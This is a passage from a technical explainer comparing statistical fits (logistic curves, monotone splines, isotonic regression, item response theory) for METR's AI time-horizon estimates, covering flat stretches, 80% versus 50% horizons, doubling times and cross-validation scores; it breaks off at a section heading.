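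Nguyen and Fithian think METR's trial of monotone splines in March failed to beat simpler fits because it used a separate spline for each AI model. This is plausible, but METR also used 15 knots and fitted the splines by least squares, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate splines.

### Nguyen and Fithian's two statistical models

Nguyen and Fithian started from a logistic fit with one slope for all AI models. Their Model 1 replaces the straight line in that fit with a monotone spline:

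ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = αⱼ − βf(x)

The parameter αⱼ is the ability of AI model j, and β is a positive slope that all AI models share. The function f is a cubic I-spline with four interior knots and non-negative coefficients. Stretching f while shrinking β would leave the predictions unchanged, so Nguyen and Fithian fix f(x) = x at the shortest and longest task lengths. They keep METR's family weights and fit the parameters by weighted maximum likelihood.

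Model 1 treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Model 2 drops this assumption using item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same table of answers. Kwa and colleagues describe METR's own fit as a version of item response theory that uses the log of human time instead of an estimated difficulty, and that gives a slope to each AI model, where the standard version gives one to each task.

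In Model 2, task i has its own difficulty:

θᵢ = f(xᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The two effects are random with mean zero. All tasks in a family share the first, while the second is specific to each task. Their typical sizes can vary with task length. The chance of success depends on αⱼ − βθᵢ, so a task can be much harder or easier for AI models than its length suggests.

Even this doesn't fully explain why an AI model tends to get the same outcome on every run of a task. Nguyen and Fithian therefore draw the success probability for each pair of AI model and task from a beta distribution centred on the predicted value. This makes repeated runs correlated, so the fit gives less weight to pairs with many runs. The family effects replace METR's family weights.

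The difficulties are unknown, so the fitting algorithm alternates between estimating them and updating the curve and abilities. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average the predicted success rate over the difficulties that a new task of a given length, from a new family, might have. They also tried estimating the difficulties first and then fitting a monotone spline to them. This simpler procedure did nearly as well as Models 1 and 2.

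Both statistical models predicted left-out tasks better than the shared-slope logistic fit on all 12 of the measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Outside the flat stretch, the fitted f is close to a straight line. Inside it, tasks differ in how hard they are for AI models, but human time is a poor predictor of which ones are harder. Nguyen and Fithian suggest this may be because the difficulty of these tasks is hard to predict from anything, or because human time is the wrong predictor for them.

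The 50% horizon is the length at which f(x) equals αⱼ/β in Model 1, and Model 2 gives essentially the same rule, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a great deal where f is flat. The three-ramp example has a similar flat stretch. Raising an AI model's ability a from 0.6 to 0.8 lengthens its 50% horizon from 2 minutes to 32 minutes. The next sixteenfold increase, to 512 minutes, requires raising a by a further 2.4, twelve times as much. The example exaggerates the effect for clarity, but this effect is why Nguyen and Fithian consider a jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

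The new estimates differ most from the logistic ones for six AI models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The spline can follow the flat stretch that a logistic curve has to cut straight through. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the AI models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have nearly the same chance of success at any given task length. For the strongest AI models, the logistic fit and both new ones nearly coincide.

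A flat stretch can still affect the 80% horizon of a stronger AI model. In the three-ramp example, raising a from 2.0 to 2.1 lengthens the 50% horizon only from 128 to 144 minutes, but roughly quadruples the 80% horizon, from 2.4 to 9.7 minutes. A small error in estimated ability would have the same effect. If Nguyen and Fithian's shape is right, an 80% horizon between 2 and 30 minutes is therefore a poor basis for comparing AI models.

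Other analyses of METR's tasks have found a straight line adequate. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from AI models' results and fitted a straight line to the log of human time, with an R² of 0.81. This result is compatible with a flat stretch because R² measures the fit over the whole range. The tasks cover 16 or 17 doublings and the flat part covers only about four, so a straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong there.

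The exact limits of the flat stretch are less certain than its existence. Four interior knots divide the range into five sections, each covering a little over three doublings if the knots were evenly spaced. A spline with so few sections can't show sharp corners, so the slope might actually change somewhat before or after 2 or 30 minutes. The flat stretch could also be specific to the tasks METR chose.

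Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty should continue for tasks longer than those in the current suite. For example, a new flat stretch at several days, where difficulty barely rises with human time, would make horizons grow very quickly without much change in ability. Detecting this would require results on long tasks, and a logistic fit wouldn't reveal it.

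### Time horizon or ability?

Model 2 estimates an ability score αⱼ for each AI model as well as a time horizon. The scores have no natural unit, so Nguyen and Fithian converted them to minutes with the formula

2^(u + vαⱼ)

and chose the constants u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 on the log scale. They were visibly closer to METR's figures than Model 2's own time horizons were.

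With two free constants, some agreement is easy to get, especially when the horizons differ by several orders of magnitude, but an R² of 0.996 means the remaining differences are small. If the log horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical gap between the two sets of figures would be about 0.19 doublings, or 14%.

The match can be explained by the ratio αⱼ/β, which both fits estimate. In a logistic fit with a shared slope, this ratio is the log of the 50% horizon, while Model 2 uses the inverse of f to convert it to a task length. Without that conversion, the ratio is an ability score, and the scores from the two fits were nearly the same after rescaling. Every task an AI model attempts contributes to its ability estimate, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on it. Nguyen and Fithian note that the scores would have disagreed if f had been further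 from a straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian infer that METR's method may be measuring general ability on the suite more than the task length at which success falls to 50%. If f isn't straight, they argue, METR's figures shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be valuable as ability scores. Reading them as ability scores would make the steady growth in METR's chart easier to interpret, since equal steps on its logarithmic axis would represent equal gains in ability. But the labels in minutes and hours would no longer mean what they appear to mean, at least for AI models in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their fits don't use release dates.

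### A typical task or the average over tasks?

When tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, "an 80% success rate at one hour" can mean an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length, or an average success rate of 80% over all one-hour tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the typical and marginal definitions.

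For example, suppose that at every length, a third of tasks are as hard for an AI model as expected for their length, a third are as hard as tasks an eighth as long, and a third are as hard as tasks eight times as long. Suppose also that the log-odds of success on each kind of task fall by 1 with each doubling of length, and that the AI model has a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Task length | Easier tasks | Typical tasks | Harder tasks | Average |
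|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 46 minutes | 99% | 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 17 minutes | nearly 100% | 94% | 46% | 80% |

At two hours, the easier tasks raise the average success rate as much as the harder ones lower it, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon. At 46 minutes, the harder tasks lower the average more, because success on them is still very low while success on the easier tasks has almost no room to improve. The 80% horizon is therefore 46 minutes for a typical task but only 17 minutes for the average across tasks.

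Moss applied a Bayesian version of item response theory to METR's data, with a separate slope for each task and random variation in difficulty around a straight line. The variation was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than expected was as hard as one 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes when he averaged success over tasks of varying difficulty. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long because METR was in effect measuring success on typical tasks.

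Thomas Kwa of METR replied in the comments that the published method is closer to measuring average success than typical success. The logistic fit uses every run on every task near a given length, including the unusually hard tasks, and METR never estimates typical difficulty. For the latest AI model in Moss's analysis, which Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5, he compared 80% horizons of about 110 minutes for a typical task, 42 minutes from METR and 5 minutes from Moss's average. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to describe METR's method as measuring typical success, but he still doubted that it measured the average properly, because it doesn't explicitly average over differences in difficulty.

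Kwa is right about what the logistic fit estimates, because a curve fitted directly to success rates at each length already reflects the mixture of easy and hard tasks. Explicit averaging is necessary only in a model that gives tasks separate difficulties, such as Moss's or Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2. But Moss has a point about accuracy, since an average of logistic curves generally isn't logistic. METR's two-parameter curve can therefore be wrong about the average at 80% success even if it is nearly right at 50%.

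The evidence suggests that the error is less than tenfold. A statistician who works with METR agreed in the same discussion that the average is the right target, but his Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss's figure for the variation in difficulty was too large because it included errors in task lengths that researchers had only estimated. The alternative curves METR tried in March also often gave longer 80% horizons for recent models. Moss thought that 80% horizons estimated from the public data depend heavily on prior assumptions, because the data give only one human time per task.

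The choice of definition affects the horizon's level more than its growth rate. In Moss's analysis, the average 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one by a roughly constant factor, so both grow at similar rates. If the exponential trend continued, the typical 80% horizon would reach one month in about February 2029 and the average one in October 2030.

An isotonic fit estimates the average success rate at each recorded task length by pooling the observed rates of neighbouring tasks, and it needs no assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. But some recorded lengths are wrong. A three-hour task recorded as 30 minutes lowers the apparent success rate at 30 minutes, which tends to shorten the 80% horizon. Kwa expected that correcting such errors would raise METR's 80% horizons, and the same should be true of horizons from an isotonic fit.

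## How do horizons change when only a falling curve is assumed?

Dropping the logistic shape tends to shorten the 50% horizons of recent AI models and lengthen their 80% horizons. In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR compared a range of curves and found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The growth rate of horizons across successive AI models changes much less. In the one published reanalysis that applies isotonic regression to many AI models, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

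### METR's comparison of curves

Barry fitted 11 alternatives to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. Two of them, isotonic regression and the monotone spline, are monotone regressions.

| Fit | How it differs from METR's logistic fit |
|---|---|
| Logistic, shared slope | All AI models have the same slope |
| Logistic with a ceiling | Multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 |
| Beta-binomial with the same ceiling | Lets each task's success rate vary around the prediction, so that repeated runs tend to agree |
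| Cauchy | Approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull | Uses a curve from survival analysis, with failure in the place of death |
| Logistic, least squares | Minimises squared error instead of maximising the likelihood |
| Cauchy, least squares | Combines the two changes |
| Isotonic | Allows any falling curve |
| Monotone spline | Allows any falling spline with 15 knots |
| Local linear | Fits a straight line around each length, using the nearest half of the data |
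| Rolling average | Averages all tasks between half and twice each length |

The last two curves can rise as well as fall. Barry wanted to show how much the results could vary and spent little time tuning each fit, so some may be set up badly.

He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was then the longest and therefore the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Across the methods he considered reasonable, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The horizons of most other AI models varied less.

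METR published most of these horizons only as points on charts. A table in the same note does give horizons for a few fits after a correction for errors in task lengths, together with the percentage change the correction made. Undoing the correction gives approximate values for Opus 4.6:

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Logistic with a ceiling | 11 hours 10 minutes | 77 minutes | 9 |
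| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 68 minutes | 10 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes | 5 |
| Local linear | Not given | 67 minutes | – |

Only the shared slope makes much difference here. It lowers the 50% horizon by about 30% and raises the 80% horizon by a little over a third. The 35% and 100% figures are therefore the extremes of the comparison, and an evaluator who changes the curve may see a far smaller effect. The local linear method is a useful check because it assumes no overall shape, and its 80% horizon is almost the same as the logistic one. However, it averages over half the suite at a time, which could hide a sharp drop.

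All of these values are well inside Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and one of his other checks supports this. When he kept the logistic curve but left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

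Most of that fall came from the five RE-Bench research problems, which are all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. An isotonic fit would still be sensitive to these problems, and could easily be more so, because they are eight-hour tasks and an isotonic fit relies on the tasks closest to the crossing.

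### Why failures on easy tasks matter so much

A logistic curve gives a success probability close to 1 for tasks far shorter than the horizon. AI models sometimes fail such tasks, and maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that are wrong.

Suppose the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on some short tasks, and an AI model fails one run in ten. Each failure subtracts 6.9 from the log-likelihood, as much as ten failures on tasks where the curve predicts 50%. Predicting 90% instead would avoid most of the penalty, but because the curve has only two parameters, this requires moving or flattening the whole curve.

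Flattening the curve shortens a strong AI model's 80% horizon and lengthens its 50% horizon. Most tasks are shorter than the model's 50% horizon, so the data determine the curve fairly well at success rates above 50% and poorly below. As the curve flattens, it pivots around the well-measured part, becoming lower at the 80% horizon, which is to the left of the pivot, and higher at the 50% horizon, which is to the right.

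Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. These figures imply that the slope b rose from about 0.41 per doubling to about 0.65. The original and steeper curves cross between five and six hours, where both give a success rate of roughly 60%. At one minute, the original curve predicts a failure rate of about 2%, and the steeper one predicts at most 0.3%.

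The same figures help explain why the ceiling had so little effect. It allows for a 0.5% failure rate on trivial tasks, but Opus 4.6's logistic curve had already flattened enough to predict four times that rate at one minute. A Cauchy curve allows for many more failures on easy tasks. If it matches a logistic curve at 50% and 80% success, it predicts about 4.6% failures where the logistic curve predicts 0.1%. Least squares reduces the problem by limiting how much an unexpected failure counts. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success adds only four times as much to the loss as one where it predicts 50%.

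Isotonic regression avoids the problem because each result affects only the nearby part of the curve. Extra successes on tasks under 15 minutes would not move a crossing at several hours.

The test shows that results on tasks of a few minutes help determine an estimate of many hours. It doesn't establish that 9 hours is the right estimate for Opus 4.6. Failures on easy tasks may come from broken tasks or from real unreliability, and an evaluator shouldn't erase real unreliability. Barry also found that removing all the SWAA tasks, which take humans less than a minute, changed horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that the influential failures are mostly on tasks of one to 15 minutes.

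Among the AI models Barry tested, only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially when he made the change. The other models' horizons were further from the end of the suite, so results on longer tasks helped determine their slopes. Adding longer tasks should stabilise the estimates for newer AI models in the same way.

### The slope penalty that METR removed

METR's own correction of 3 March 2026 provides a second case in which a flatter curve distorted the horizons. Until then, its software had chosen the parameters that maximised

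10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − (slope)²

The second term, the penalty, pulls the slope towards zero, where task length would make no difference to success. METR has kept the term for convenience but raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, so the penalty no longer has any practical effect.

The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong AI models, for the reason given above, but lowered it for weak ones, because most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon and the curve therefore pivots at a task length above that horizon. The penalty generally lowered 80% horizons at every level of ability.

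The correction reduced recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, METR first published a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The corrected figures are 11 hours 59 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes. The slope b rose only from 0.37 to 0.41, but this lowered the 50% horizon by about two and a half hours.

Barry thought it might make sense to pull slopes towards their average, but saw no good reason to pull them towards zero. Pulling them all the way to the average gives the shared-slope fit, which did best at predicting left-out tasks. It implies that the 50% horizon is about 5.2 times the 80% horizon for every AI model. A shared slope stops a few odd failures from distorting one AI model's curve, but it also prevents the fit from showing any real differences in how sharply success falls.

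### Isotonic horizons for 18 AI models

In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gabor Gulyas instead fits a separate isotonic curve to each of 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025. The work is one person's web page with code. Its table lists horizons read from median bootstrap curves, without confidence intervals.

The table gives half of his 18 AI models. The last column, G[T], is a summary of the whole curve.

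| AI model | Released | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% | G[T] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 49 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 26% | 3.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 18% | 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 2.4 minutes | 45 minutes | 5% | 17 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 22 minutes | 58 minutes | 38% | 52 minutes |
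| o3 | April 2025 | 51 minutes | 1.6 hours | 54% | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 61% | 2.6 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours | 70% | 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.5 hours | 3.7 hours | 41% | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1.7 hours | 6.2 hours | 27% | 4.4 hours |

These 50% horizons can be much shorter than METR's. GPT-5's is 1.8 hours, about half the 3 hours 34 minutes METR published in January, although part of that difference comes from the slope penalty, which was still in place. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has an isotonic horizon of 2.0 minutes, compared with METR's 3.6. The penalty can't account for that gap, because it tended to lower the horizons of weak AI models.

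The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon varies far more with isotonic fits than with logistic curves. Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons were between 17% and 25% of their 50% horizons, while Gulyas's were between 5% and 70%. A logistic fit would need a slope of 0.33 to produce a ratio of 5% and a slope of 2.7 to produce 70%. An isotonic fit requires only that the 80% horizon be no longer than the 50% horizon.

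Some of the variation may be real. The 5% ratio for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet means that its success rate fell from 80% to 50% over more than four doublings of task length, from 2.4 to 45 minutes. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a month earlier, has a similar gap, from 3 to 46.5 minutes. Both gaps cover most of the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time. An AI model whose success rate is between 50% and 80% across that range should have widely separated 50% and 80% horizons.

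Other changes in the horizon look more like the jumps that isotonic crossings are prone to. The best 50% horizon in the table rose only from 1.6 to 2.0 hours between o3 in April 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, and then GPT-5.2 reached 6.2 hours within a month. This pattern would appear if success dropped abruptly on tasks of about two hours and then stayed level near 50% over a long range of task lengths. That level block could reflect the real difficulty of tasks in that range, or it could equally depend on a few tasks that happen to be in the suite.

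### A summary of the whole curve

G[T] is less exposed to jumps because it doesn't depend on a crossing. Gulyas describes it as a geometric mean capability time, computed from the integral of the full curve. In the notation used here, that corresponds to

log2 G[T] = x₀ + the area under p(x) from x₀ to x₁

where x₀ is the log-length of the shortest task and x₁ that of the longest. The name makes sense if each attempt has a random limit T, so that the AI model succeeds on tasks shorter than T and fails on longer ones. If the chance that T exceeds a given length is the success rate at that length, G[T] is the geometric mean of T, provided that no limit falls outside the suite's range.

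In the eight-length example, with straight lines between the fitted rates, the area is 6.02 and G[T] is 65 minutes. Raising the rate at 240 minutes from 0.59 to 0.61 more than doubled the interpolated 50% horizon, but it lengthens G[T] only from 71 to 72 minutes because the fitted curve as a whole hardly changes.

If a logistic curve falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% within the suite, G[T] equals the 50% horizon, because the curve is symmetric and the area missing before the midpoint equals the area remaining after it. For other shapes, G[T] and the 50% horizon can differ. Gemini 3 Pro's G[T] of 3.5 hours is well above its 50% horizon of 2 hours, which implies that it still solves a fair share of much longer tasks. GPT-5.2's G[T] is below its 50% horizon, because its curve stays above 50% out to six hours but falls well below 100% before then.

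One drawback of G[T] is that it doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, so users can't use it to judge how reliable an AI model is at a given task length. It also leaves out any success beyond the longest task. If an AI model succeeds half the time at 30 hours, G[T] doesn't count what it could do at 60, so G[T] will increasingly understate the strongest AI models unless evaluators add longer tasks.

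### Doubling times

Gulyas fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure against release date. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Measure | Logistic fit | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | Doubles every 121 days (R² 0.916) | Doubles every 130 days (R² 0.852) |
| 80% horizon | Doubles every 121 days (R² 0.901) | Doubles every 111 days (R² 0.881) |
| G[T] | Doubles every 128 days (R² 0.916) | Doubles every 130 days (R² 0.921) |

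Ordinary least squares on Gulyas's 18 published isotonic horizons reproduces these results to within a day and 0.002 in R². For the 50% horizon, the same calculation gives a 95% interval of about 106 to 167 days, assuming the AI models are independent. The difference between his logistic estimate of 121 days and his isotonic estimate of 130 days is small compared with that interval. It is also no larger than the difference between his logistic estimate and the 131 days METR reported in January, which METR also obtained with a logistic curve but from a different selection of AI models.

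The isotonic 50% horizons are more scattered around their trend, typically deviating from it by about one doubling. This is to be expected, since isotonic crossings are less precise. G[T] removes the extra scatter, and the two fits give almost the same trend on that measure.

Gulyas's isotonic figures weakly suggest that 80% horizons are growing faster than 50% horizons. If real, this would mean that AI models are becoming more reliable relative to the length of tasks they can complete. In his table, the 80% horizon falls from 26% of the 50% horizon for GPT-4 to 5% in October 2024, rises to 70% in November 2025 and drops to 27% a month later. A steady trend fits these ratios poorly, and the difference between the two growth rates could be due to chance.

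METR cites the similarity between its 50% and 80% trends as a reason to expect the same growth at higher success rates. The isotonic results slightly weaken that argument. METR calculates both horizons from the same two parameters, so its trends can diverge only if the slopes change systematically over time.

### Why the trend is more stable than the horizons

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger objection that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, because each additional task a new AI model solves will push its horizon further along the trend line. If so, fitting a different curve should break the trend.

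Participants in the forum discussion tried this. One of them used local linear regression to estimate the success rate at each point on a fine grid of task lengths. The lengths at which he couldn't reject a true rate of 50% formed a 95% confidence set for the horizon, and he took the middle of that set as his estimate. His confidence intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because tasks far from the 50% crossing no longer helped to locate it, but the overall trend was similar. A METR researcher fitted a straight line to success against log-length and also found exponential growth, though some of the fits were very bad and had huge error bars.

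The METR researcher's explanation was that the tasks are spread roughly evenly in log-length and that AI models' raw scores have improved at a roughly constant rate. The formula for G[T] makes this exact. If tasks are spread evenly over L doublings, the area under the success curve is L times the average success rate S, so

log2 G[T] = x₀ + L × S

Because the suite's range spans 16 doublings of task length, G[T] doubles each time average success rises by 6.25 percentage points. For G[T] to double every 130 days, average success must rise by about 17.5 points a year. The 50% horizon follows the same formula for a logistic curve that lies well inside the suite's range. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* made a similar point, that a logistic curve puts the horizon in the middle of the range where success falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, as do many other methods.

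The objection is therefore partly right. With any sensible curve, the logarithmic scale turns steady gains in score into exponential gains in horizon. But the steady rise in scores with release date doesn't come from the curve. If AI models had stopped improving for a year, their horizons would have stopped growing too, whichever fit the evaluator used.

Large shifts in single horizons also have less effect on the doubling time when the trend is long. If a new curve multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. The worst case is a shift that grows over time. Horizons with a doubling time of 121 days double about 8.3 times in the 1,003 days that Gulyas's data cover. Suppose a different curve leaves the first AI model's horizon unchanged and shortens later ones by a steadily growing amount, up to 35% for the last. That removes 0.62 doublings and raises the doubling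 time to 131 days.

ErnestScribbler found much the same when he varied the human task times and kept the same curve. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

The choice of curve affects growth estimates over short periods far more than it affects the long-run rate. Over one year at a doubling time of 121 days, horizons double about three times, so losing 0.62 doublings would lengthen the estimated doubling time to about 152 days. A claim that progress has sped up in the past year is therefore far more sensitive to the choice of curve than the long-run rate is, as is the ranking of two AI models released a few weeks apart.

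Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the numbers that mattered most in the original work were the long-run slope and the date at which AI models would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours), rather than any single horizon. The choice of curve has a noticeable but limited effect on that date. If the horizon started at Opus 4.6's logistic estimate of 12 hours and doubled every 121 days, it would reach one month in about 460 days. If it started 35% lower and doubled every 130 days, it would take about 575 days, almost four months longer.

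## Which fits predict unseen tasks best?

In published comparisons, a monotone spline whose shape all AI models share predicts left-out tasks best. One analysis found that separate isotonic fits predict better than METR's logistic curves, but another found no advantage.

Nobody knows the true success curve, and a flexible curve will always closely match the data it was fitted to, so evaluators compare fits by cross-validation. They fit each curve to part of the data, score its predictions for the rest, and repeat until they have left out every part once. The ranking can depend on the scoring rule and on how they divide the data.

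### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the fit gave to the actual outcome. Evaluators average each score over all left-out runs, and lower is better.

| Predicted success rate | Brier score if the run succeeds | Brier score if it fails | Log loss if the run succeeds | Log loss if it fails |
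|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Both are proper scoring rules. If the true success rate is p and the fit predicts f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term depends on the fit. On tasks with a 50% success rate, a perfect prediction still scores 0.25, and a prediction that is off by 10 percentage points scores 0.26 on average. Small differences in the average score can therefore reflect sizeable differences between curves.

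### A score for a single horizon

The elementary score at level q adds q for each failure on a task whose predicted success rate is above q, and 1 − q for each success on a task whose predicted rate is below q. A falling curve predicts a rate above q for exactly the tasks shorter than its q-horizon, so two fits with the same q-horizon get the same score.

At q = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the 80% horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. Extending the horizon over another group of tasks therefore improves the score only if the AI model succeeds on more than 80% of them.

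In the eight-length example, any 50% horizon between 60 and 120 minutes gives an average elementary score of 0.125 at q = 0.5. The logistic horizon of 88 minutes and the interpolated isotonic horizon of 98 minutes therefore score the same. A horizon between 120 and 240 minutes scores slightly worse, at 0.1375.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that every proper score for pass/fail outcomes is a weighted combination of elementary scores, one for each probability level. The Brier score weights all levels equally. Log loss weights level q in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)), so the 99% level counts about 25 times as much as the 50% level, and the weight grows without limit as q approaches 100%. A fit can therefore have good 50% and 80% horizons and still do badly on log loss because of its predictions for very easy tasks.

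*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposes the Murphy diagram, which plots the elementary score at every level. If one fit's curve is lower everywhere, that fit is better under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score.

### When an isotonic fit predicts certainty

An isotonic fit predicts exactly 100% for the shortest tasks if the AI model succeeded on all of them. A single failure on a left-out task in that range then makes the average log loss infinite. Success on a long task with a predicted rate of 0% has the same effect. METR's logistic curve never reaches 0% or 100%, so its log loss is always finite.

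Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) ran into this problem in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* when they turned the scores of machine-learning classifiers into probabilities. They compared isotonic regression with Platt's method, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve. In one test with 1,000 observations for fitting the curve, isotonic regression had infinite log loss for all six classifiers, but its Brier score was better than that of Platt's method for five of them.

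That test shows a free monotone curve can predict better than a logistic one when there is enough data. But 1,000 separate observations is more than four times the number of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Vovk and colleagues cite an earlier report that isotonic regression overfits more than Platt's method when data is scarce.

The usual way to avoid infinite scores is clipping, which moves predictions of 0% and 100% slightly inwards. For example, scikit-learn's *log_loss* function moves them by the smallest step that the computer's number format can represent near 1, so the penalty is finite but still very large.

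| Limits on the predictions | Log loss from one failure after a prediction of 100% | Effect on the average over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite |
| scikit-learn, double precision | 36 | +0.036 |
| scikit-learn, single precision | 16 | +0.016 |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 6.9 | +0.007 |
| 1% and 99% | 4.6 | +0.005 |

The choice of limits can change which fit has the lower log loss, but it barely affects the Brier score or the horizons. Evaluators should therefore report the limits and use the same ones for every fit.

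A reviewer of Vovk and colleagues' paper suggested adding two invented observations to the data instead. For a success curve, these would be a failure on a task shorter than all the real ones and a success on a task longer than all of them. If an AI model succeeded on the 50 shortest tasks, the fit would predict a success rate of 50/51, or 98%, for them. The adjustment gets smaller as the evidence grows, whereas a fixed limit stays the same.

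### Three comparisons on METR's data

The published comparisons differ in what they leave out and in which fits they include.

| | Barry | Gulyas | Nguyen and Fithian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out each time | One task family, for one AI model | One fifth of the data | One fifth of the task families |
| Scores | Squared error and log loss | Brier score and log loss | Brier score, log loss, and elementary scores near 50% and 80% |
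| Separate isotonic fits | Included | Included | Not included |
| Best predictions | Logistic with a shared slope | Isotonic | Shared monotone splines |

For each AI model, Alexander Barry of METR left out that model's runs on one task family at a time, fitted the curve without them, then predicted them. He left out whole families because tasks in the same family can be very similar, so the result on one task may reveal the likely result on another. When he combined the results, he gave families the same weights as in METR's main fit.

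The logistic fit with one slope for all AI models did best on both scores. Local linear smoothing, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits came next, with similar results to each other. Barry doesn't list isotonic regression or the monotone spline in that group. He also tried pulling each AI model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as he pulled harder.

Gabor Gulyas reached a different result in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*. He compared isotonic regression with METR's logistic curve for 18 AI models, using five-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a fifth of the data each time. The isotonic fits had a Brier score of 0.1115 against 0.1212, an improvement of 8%, and a log loss of 0.368 against 0.376, an improvement of 2%. He doesn't report the uncertainty in either difference or how he treated predictions of 0% or 100%.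 The log-loss gap is 0.008, so a few such predictions could reverse it under some of the limits in the table above.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, log loss and two elementary scores, one averaged over levels from 45% to 55% and the other over levels from 75% to 85%. Averaging over nearby levels reduces noise. They calculated each score with three weightings, giving 12 measures in total. One weighting counts every task equally, another counts every family equally, and the third is METR's compromise between the two.

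The shared-slope logistic fit beat METR's original logistic fit on 11 of the 12, which agrees with Barry's result. Nguyen and Fithian's two statistical models, both built on a shared monotone spline, beat the shared-slope fit on all 12. In their Murphy diagram, which weights families equally, the splines are ahead at nearly every level above 40%.

Winning on all 12 measures is weaker evidence than 12 independent wins would be, because the measures use the same runs, and the Brier score and log loss are combinations of elementary scores. A fit that wins on one measure is therefore likely to win on others. Much of the gain also comes from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which lie in the flat stretch. For most individual AI models, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. These results give little reason to prefer the spline for the strongest AI models, whose fitted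 curves are nearly the same under both methods.

### Why Barry and Gulyas disagree

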